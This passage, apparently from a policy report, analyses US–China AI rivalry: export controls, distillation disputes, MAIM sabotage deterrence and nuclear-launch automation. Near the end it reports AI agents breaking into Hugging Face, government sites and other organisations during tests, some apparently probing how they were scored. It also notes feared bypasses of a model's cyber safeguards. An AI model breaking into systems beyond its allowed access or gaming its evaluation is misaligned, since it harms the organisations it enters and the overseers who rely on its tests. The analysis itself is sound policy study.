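The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled this kind of escalation in the 1930s, with arms spending in mind. Call one state's effort x and its rival's y. For two states that behave alike, his equations are

change in x = ay − mx + g

change in y = ax − my + g

Here a is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's effort, and m is how strongly the cost of its own effort holds it back. Grievance, g, is the hostility that would make it act even if its rival had done nothing. When both efforts equal x, each changes at the rate g − (m − a)x. If m is larger than a, both efforts settle at g/(m − a). Otherwise they grow without limit.

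With g = 1, m = 0.8 and a = 0.5, each state's effort settles at 1/(0.8 − 0.5), or about 3.3. If a rises to 0.9, each state reacts to its rival more strongly than cost restrains it, so both keep increasing their effort. The table shows both cases for states that start with zero effort and adjust once a round.

| Round | Effort of each state, a = 0.5 | Effort of each state, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
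| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 57.3 |

After two rounds the cases still look much alike, so an observer early in a dispute could easily mistake one for the other.

If grievance (g) falls to 0.5, the stable case settles at 1.7 instead of 3.3, but the other case still grows without limit. A friendly summit therefore can't end a runaway escalation unless it also changes how the governments react or what their measures cost them. Escalation can level off even if only one state reacts less strongly. With g at its original value, if one state reacts at a rate of 0.9 and the other at 0.5, their efforts settle at about 8.9 and 6.8.

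Richardson's equations leave out most of diplomacy. In the model, states don't look ahead, make conditional threats or trade one measure for another, and their reaction and cost rates never change. The model also ignores the main purpose of a chip control, which is to reduce what the rival can do. Alternating moves aren't necessarily reactions either, because a government may use the other side's move as an excuse to announce something it had already planned. There have been too few moves since 2022 to estimate the rates, so the model can't predict what Washington and Beijing will do next. It is more useful for asking what would have to change for them to stop retaliating.

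### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on civilian technology with military uses. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links between chips. A year later the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rule and closed that gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a steady expansion of the controls since 2022, "in fits and starts", to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI.

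China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 2 December 2024 Washington announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended US export controls to more goods made abroad and put more Chinese companies on the US trade blacklist. The clearest case of retaliation came the next day, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony.

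In 2025 the chip dispute became part of a general trade war. China put controls on seven rare earth elements that April, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). At the end of September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China broadened its rare earth controls ten days later.

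Trump and Xi Jinping stopped this exchange in Busan in late October. China suspended the minerals ban for a year and paused the newest rare earth controls. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the ownership rule for a year. The Straits Times credits Beijing's export controls with helping to make Washington back down. Shortages and tariffs had made further effort more expensive for both governments, which in Richardson's terms is a rise in m, a value his model treats as fixed.

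### Partial reopening, and a dispute over copied models

Washington then loosened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales wouldn't divert factory capacity from American orders, and buyers had to screen their customers so that banned parties couldn't use the chips remotely.

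Meanwhile, the dispute over distillation was getting worse. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions, so it needs only an account, not the other model's weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House followed that spring with a memo alleging copying on an industrial scale.

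Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the American companies object when rivals distil American models secretly and against the terms of service. The companies' evidence is mostly in their own records, which outsiders can't check, and they have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out. The accusation still matters for export policy, because if Chinese labs can make up for missing chips by learning from American models, Washington has a reason to restrict access to the models too.

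American officials have separately punished ordinary theft of files. A court convicted Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his Chinese start-up and on MiraclePlus, a venture firm that it said had provided seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denied investing. China's Commerce Ministry later said that American sanctions on AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft had no factual basis. Ding's conviction makes that claim hard to maintain about him, but it doesn't show that the investors did anything wrong.

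### Foreigners lose access to two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

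The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaws shown to it were "minor" and called the order a misunderstanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released an updated Fable in September.

A technical weakness prompted the order, which treated British and Chinese customers the same way, so the episode doesn't fit a cycle of retaliation between Washington and Beijing. But it showed that Washington could cut off every foreign user of a leading model within a day. That gave any government that had planned to rely on American AI another reason to want its own.

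### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them, often in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The bureau had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, since no goods, software or technology went to the customer. The rule it filed on 16 November reversed that position for AI chips. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

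Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world that uses American-controlled chips needs a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

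At the working speed used earlier for an H100, 750 of them would take about five months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-R1 required, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. So the rule still allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips to train a model like those of early 2025, but not a frontier model. The rule also treats data centres that work as a single network as one, which should make it harder to spread a large training run over several small sites.

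Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US government thinks too many of these chips end up in China. The rule exempts chips for American-owned data centres in those countries if the exporter reports them. It also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use.

Beijing objected within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The condition left Washington room to soften the rule before Beijing acted. Data centres already serving Chinese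 companies had 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

### The two weeks that followed

The next moves came quickly, but they didn't all make the dispute worse.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | | Keeps its ban on mineral exports to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 25–26 November | Announces plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods | Reserves the right to respond, and asks for talks |
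| 30 November | Warns companies about the risks of doing business in China | Announces export controls on advanced robots from 29 December |
| 1 December | | Condemns the warning and lists American measures it wants stopped |

China's decision to extend its suspension of mineral export controls by two months is the strongest evidence against an automatic cycle of retaliation. The suspension was about to expire, and China could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the extension roughly matched the end of the tariff deal. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that China suspended only one clause of its 2024 notice. The other clause, a ban on exports of dual-use goods to the American military, remained in force throughout.

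The robot controls are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the Chinese measure a tit-for-tat response. But it quotes Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks China is imposing controls, one by one, on the technologies in which its companies play a leading part. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, so under that approach robots would have faced controls anyway. Beijing justified the controls by saying that some of the robots could do reconnaissance or bomb disposal, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

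The planned tariff looked more like part of the trade negotiations than a new hostile measure. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the 20% rate was in line with what China had already agreed with the Trump administration, but that Washington might double it if the talks failed.

China's complaint of 1 December covered much more than chips. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), the Commerce Ministry counts more than 20 American telecommunications measures since Busan, and also cites investment restrictions and sanctions. Some of these came from agencies following their own mandates, which may not have been thinking about the truce, but officials in Beijing could still have seen them as a coordinated campaign.

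### Have the controls worked?

The controls are probably a large part of why China has so little of the world's AI compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Smuggled and rented chips covered part of the shortfall, so the November rule could have a real effect if Washington enforces it.

The effect of export controls on Chinese models is less clear. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American ones despite the Americans' large advantage in hardware, so the controls seem to have achieved little. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, and the gap might have closed completely. Distillation also makes the comparison harder, because a small gap in quality could hide a large gap in what Chinese labs could build on their own.

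Critics say the controls pushed China to make its own chips. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, argues in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) that they strengthened Chinese officials' belief that the country can't depend on anyone else for critical technology. But he also says China had made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a national goal by 2020, two years before the first chip rule, so the controls can't have started the effort. They did give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls whose company, Nvidia, could lose sales to them, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

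Chinese-made chips have not yet replaced the missing imports. By Epoch AI's count, China's share of new compute is small even with those chips included. This could change over a decade, and the United States would then lose much of its ability to slow China by withholding chips.

Andrade also uses three conditions from political scientist William Norris to judge when economic pressure gives a government bargaining power. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. Andrade thinks American tariffs and export controls have met none of them. His claim about the second condition is too strong for AI chips, because there would be little smuggling if China could easily buy equally good chips elsewhere. He is right about the first, as the minerals ban showed.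 Whether the third is met depends on what the United States demands. China is unlikely to agree to stay behind permanently in return for chips, but it might accept a narrow commitment, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Washington has not publicly offered that kind of exchange. The truce traded minerals for tariff relief, and the published January 2026 conditions for chip sales concern exporters and their customers, not Chinese AI policy. The controls gave the United States something to concede in a trade negotiation, but there is no sign that they have led to any restraint on AI.

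### Time for safety, or lost trust

Dario Amodei and other supporters of tight controls want a long lead partly so that American developers have room to slow down. If the Tom's Hardware forecast is right, the latest controls might add about two months to that lead, enough for a serious round of testing. But the extra time would do little for safety if American companies spent it building the next model, and the November rule doesn't require them to spend it on testing. Trump has also said that he won't put on the brakes.

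Export controls might also help with verification, by making data centres find out who owns their customers and add up how much compute each group uses. Inspectors would need the same information to enforce a compute cap. But a ban also leads to some smuggling, and inspectors would be most likely to miss smuggled chips. A larger Chinese chip industry would also mean more factories to monitor in a country that might not admit inspectors.

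The case against the controls starts with how Beijing sees them. China's ministries said the November rule contradicted what Trump and Xi had agreed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Because the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, the rule adds to Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was similarly doubtful about the Shenzhen summit, saying in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that it wouldn't change America's decision to compete and that nobody should have "excessive illusions".

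Yet the controls haven't ended the talks. In Shenzhen, on the day the rule took effect, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times. Washington and Beijing can evidently discuss AI while fighting over chips, but limits on frontier AI would need much more trust than talks do. On current evidence, the damage to trust is therefore a stronger objection to controls for people who want a binding treaty than for those who want only talks.

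Andrade is more optimistic about AI than about trade, because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier and few commercial ties have formed around training models. The November rule suggests that these ties are already more extensive than he thinks, since Washington wouldn't need to regulate data centres in Malaysia or Brazil if Chinese developers did all their work in China.

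### Where leaders stopped the escalation

December 2024 and most of 2025 fit Richardson's model well, with each new restriction following the last within days or weeks. The Busan truce and the reopening of some chip sales in January 2026 broke the pattern. In November, Beijing responded to a major new chip rule with a threat and an extended concession. For a time, at least, it was acting like the state in the model whose mild reactions keep an unequal arms race from escalating without limit.

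China had practical reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". She thought Beijing attributed the new rule to divisions inside the US government and saw Trump as its best hope of limiting the damage. Reimposing the rare earth controls would have destroyed the truce and perhaps Trump's goodwill.

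This restraint depends on temporary measures and on two leaders. The two governments had already extended the truce once, to 10 January 2027, and as of 1 December they had not announced another extension. China's pause on further rare earth controls also ends on 10 January, the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and the 90-day period for data centres ends in mid-February. A new Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, which gives them one chance to extend the truce in person before it expires.

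## Sabotage threats, automated retaliation and other military responses

Export controls slow a rival's AI without force, but a government that fears the rival's progress could also turn to military means. It could threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, automate more of its own nuclear forces, or start a crash programme to get ahead. All of these are meant to improve safety, but some could cause the war or accident it wanted to prevent.

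Four questions help to pick out the countermeasures most likely to backfire:

- Does the measure rest on a false estimate of the rival's strength?
- Does it leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis?
- Does it invite the rival to take a matching step?
- Does it increase the danger that the government wanted to reduce?

A measure can do badly on one of these and still be worth taking, because doing nothing has risks too. Three Cold War cases show how the problems arise.

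### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

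The American build-up continued after the estimate behind it was discredited. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the administration still sped up its missile programmes and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had ended up with more weapons than it had planned or needed because it had prepared for a possible Soviet build-up. America's actual lead also worried Moscow, and was probably one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for secretly sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

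Satellites could correct missile counts because launchers are visible from above. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what models can do are also imprecise and often misleading. A mistaken belief in an "AI gap" might therefore last longer than one in a missile gap.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow. American analysts suspected that a second, larger Soviet network could also shoot down missiles, though it turned out to be meant for aircraft. The United States responded with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, so that some would get through any defence and because the military wanted to hit more targets. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences to two small sites each, which removed much of the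 reason for the new warheads. The United States kept them anyway, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own a few years later.

Putting several warheads on each missile was dangerous because it gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. A government that fears losing its missiles this way has a reason to launch them at the first warning.

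Both sides also had submarines, so neither could actually disarm the other this way. But American worries about vulnerable silos helped justify another missile, the MX, which carried ten warheads. The United States had wanted to make sure it could retaliate, but both sides ended up with more reason to fire early.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could order retaliation. The Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in 1983 could reach their targets in under ten minutes. American officials said these missiles couldn't reach Moscow, but Soviet planners didn't believe them.

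The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

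Rendall and colleagues cite this "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The precedent is only partial, because Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter may have given leaders more time, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. But the officers in the bunker would have had very little time and nobody to consult. An accidental explosion and a communications failure during a crisis could have looked to them like an attack.

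Moscow also kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly only in 1993. A threat can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it, so the Soviet Union accepted the risk of an accident without getting much deterrence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

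The argument starts with a project that other states would fear. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors. The developer might dominate its rivals if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Because either outcome would threaten rivals, the paper predicts that they would threaten sabotage rather than wait.

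The threat would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step would give the developer a chance to stop or negotiate. If Washington and Beijing both expected this response, neither would attempt a recursion, and each would develop AI more slowly and where the other could see it. Either country could make the threat. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks how the United States might respond if Beijing were on the brink of superintelligence.

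The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would work for some years, until states could move to something more stable with proper verification.

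MAIM would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects, could disrupt them, knew which line it must not cross, and believed that the other would act. Critics have challenged all four conditions.

### Could states see and stop each other's projects?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, understate how hard reliable observation is. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that part of their plan is also circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat. It could threaten something else that its rival values, but that would be a kind of blackmail, which states tend to resist.

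Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced governments can already access their information. That is plausible today, but it means MAIM works best while security stays bad. Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, accepts this consequence in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggesting that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can keep watching. The same weak security would also help thieves, and a stolen model is much harder to control than a missile.

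Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. Developers monitor training closely and could restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, which he calls a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, as he writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

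Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is very exposed now. Data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to build underground, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this soon would take a lot of time and effort and make the developer less competitive. They may be right about the next few years, but the United States and China are not equally exposed. The United States has several times as much compute, so China would have to disrupt far more to have the same effect.

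### Why delay may not deter

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND researchers soon after the proposal came out, raises a further problem. A state loses its project whether it halts under threat or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to halt.

An invented example shows when the threat would work. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and trying to build it costs 5. Sabotage stops the project with probability s and may also do extra damage D, for example to the power grid. Going ahead is then worth

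100(1 − s) − sD − 5

and halting is worth 0.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra damage | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 45 |
| 90% | 0 | 5 |
| 96% | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |
| 50% | 100 | −5 |

If sabotage destroys only the project, it has to work more than 95% of the time. If it is less reliable, the rival must also threaten wider damage. Abecassis also concludes, without using numbers, that MAIM would have to rely on punishment as well as on blocking the project. He thinks punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

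Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't make anyone halt. Protection against sabotage uses up money and time that would otherwise go into research. A threat aimed at the riskiest methods also gives a developer a reason to choose safer ones. A state that ignored every warning would at least have revealed its intentions. The example understates the case for MAIM because it leaves out what each side gains from the other's restraint if both halt, so halting could be worth more than 0.

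### Where is the line, and who would enforce it?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction (MAD) had a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for normal business. AI development has no such trigger. Companies already use AI to help build AI, and through what strategists call "salami slicing", they can hand over a little more of the work each month without ever giving a rival an obvious reason to act.

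Abecassis thinks drawing the line at fully automated research is also too late, because recursive self-improvement might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months to years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

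The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because an attack that blacked out a country would be unmistakable even if nobody had defined the threshold in advance, while a gradual increase in automated research would not. Abecassis proposes drawing the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see. That would make MAIM more workable, but it would also forbid much more. States would be threatening to attack over ordinary data centres, and the limit would delay many of AI's benefits.

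A state must also believe that its rival would carry out the threat. Peter Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. If China sabotaged an American project to avoid being dominated, it might risk nuclear war, and its leaders might prefer to take their chances with American superintelligence. People also see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that MAIM is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that those words describe the bid for dominance and that sabotage would be self-defence.

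Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but with estimates like these, someone can find each step of the argument fairly likely and still expect the whole to fail.

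### How MAIM does on the four tests

MAIM could easily rest on a false estimate, since each side would be judging secret projects from outside. It would also leave leaders less time to decide if they believed that a recursion might finish within weeks. Each state would prepare to attack the other's data centres and would hide or protect its own. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

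Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states that feared superintelligence would plan sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would at least add agreed steps, talks and inspections. This is their best argument, but it depends on how likely sabotage would be without MAIM. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper suggests that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A government that announced MAIM as its policy would spread that belief.

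Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, are more open to deterrence. They prefer cooperation but think "carefully crafted" deterrence measures might also help discourage a rival from racing. MAIM's supporters and critics agree most about verification and communication. Nearly all of them want both improved, which would be useful even if nobody threatened sabotage.

Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but would keep watching them closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies more resilient to AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would justify a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller, also favours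 resilience, whatever course AI takes.

Resilience does well on most of the tests, but one part of it resembles missile defence. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres so that a first strike could not destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this as a drastic escalation, because it removes the rival's last means of stopping a dangerous project. Hidden and dispersed data centres would also be harder for treaty inspectors to find. Protecting hospitals, banks and power grids has neither drawback.

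### Crash programmes

A government that fears a rival will build AGI first can also respond by trying to build it sooner. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The original Manhattan Project does badly on the tests. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared a German one, but Germany had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942. Allied investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944, and the project continued. The Soviet Union then hurried to match it and tested a bomb in 1949. Starting the project was reasonable, since American leaders couldn't have known in 1942 how little Germany had achieved. The case is a stronger argument for rechecking estimates of a rival's progress, and for deciding beforehand what would justify stopping, than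 for not starting.

A crash programme for AI would also carry the risk, described earlier, that developers in a hurry neglect safety. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that talk of an AI arms race creates new dangers. Companies can neglect safety work even without a government programme. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team working on how to control superintelligence, having reportedly never given it the promised 20% of the company's computing power. Competition may not have been the cause, but the case shows how easily a company can drop such a promise.

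Exercises at RAND suggest that government control could make an AI programme less careful, even though officials could order a pause without worrying about profits. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to notice mistakes.

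### Automating nuclear warning and launch

Faster weapons leave less time to decide, and a government might use AI to speed up its response. The United States and China have said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and other nuclear powers have given similar assurances. Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that all of them would keep these commitments. A weaker state that was falling behind might find automatic retaliation attractive, as the Soviet Union did.

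Promises about the final decision also don't cover the steps before it. An AI system could read the radar and satellite data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president ten minutes to decide whether to order it. Humans would formally be in control, but they would have little basis for disagreeing with the system.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles.

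Because real attacks are so rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10,000, about ten out of every 11 alarms will be false. If the system raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000 instead, about half of its alarms would still be false.

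AI could help by reducing false alarms. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might also make decisions more rational in some cases, but they point out that it could miss things people grasp intuitively, repeat biases in its training data, or be deceived by an enemy. It is probably safest as a second check that can cast doubt on an alarm. It becomes dangerous if a government relies on it to shorten the time before launch.

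### When an accident looks like an attack

All of these responses assume that a state knows who is doing what to it. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

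METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them. Rendall and colleagues cite the METR and OpenAI reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. Some of OpenAI's agents also got into the Australian government data portal mentioned earlier. In September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Nothing public suggests that any government mistook these incidents for an attack by another state.

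Suppose the agents had instead entered a Chinese ministry's network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, no demand for money, and a trail leading to an American company that works with the US government. All of this would have pointed to a state operation. Washington might have taken several days to learn what had happened, and until then it would have had little evidence to offer over a hotline.

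A state could also pass off a real attack as an accident. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's tool for their 2025 campaign, so tracing an attack to an American AI company doesn't show who ordered it. Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to get even harder, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits.

MAIM would make this confusion more dangerous. If each side had announced that it would begin with covert interference, an escaped agent in an AI company's network would look like the start of a sabotage campaign, and an unexplained training failure might too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer who fears sabotage will show restraint no matter who might carry it out. That may be true of the threat, but once sabotage seems to have begun, the victim has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom.

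Governments have long experience of ambiguous intrusions and have usually responded slowly. The United States discovered in December 2020 that hackers had entered several of its departments through SolarWinds software, and it did not impose sanctions on Russia until April 2021. An escaped AI agent would be most dangerous if it reached a military or nuclear network while leaders were already expecting an attack, because they might feel unable to wait for an investigation.

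Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents could keep happening in a world that relies on autonomous agents. Officials might then learn to suspect an accident before an attack, which would make a mistaken reprisal less likely but a real attack easier to hide.

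## How long arms control has taken, and how far AI moves meanwhile

Governments could reduce the risk of mistaking an AI accident for an attack by agreeing in advance on what to report and what to forbid. Rivals have usually needed years to settle such terms, and AI will keep changing while they negotiate.

### Ten treaties

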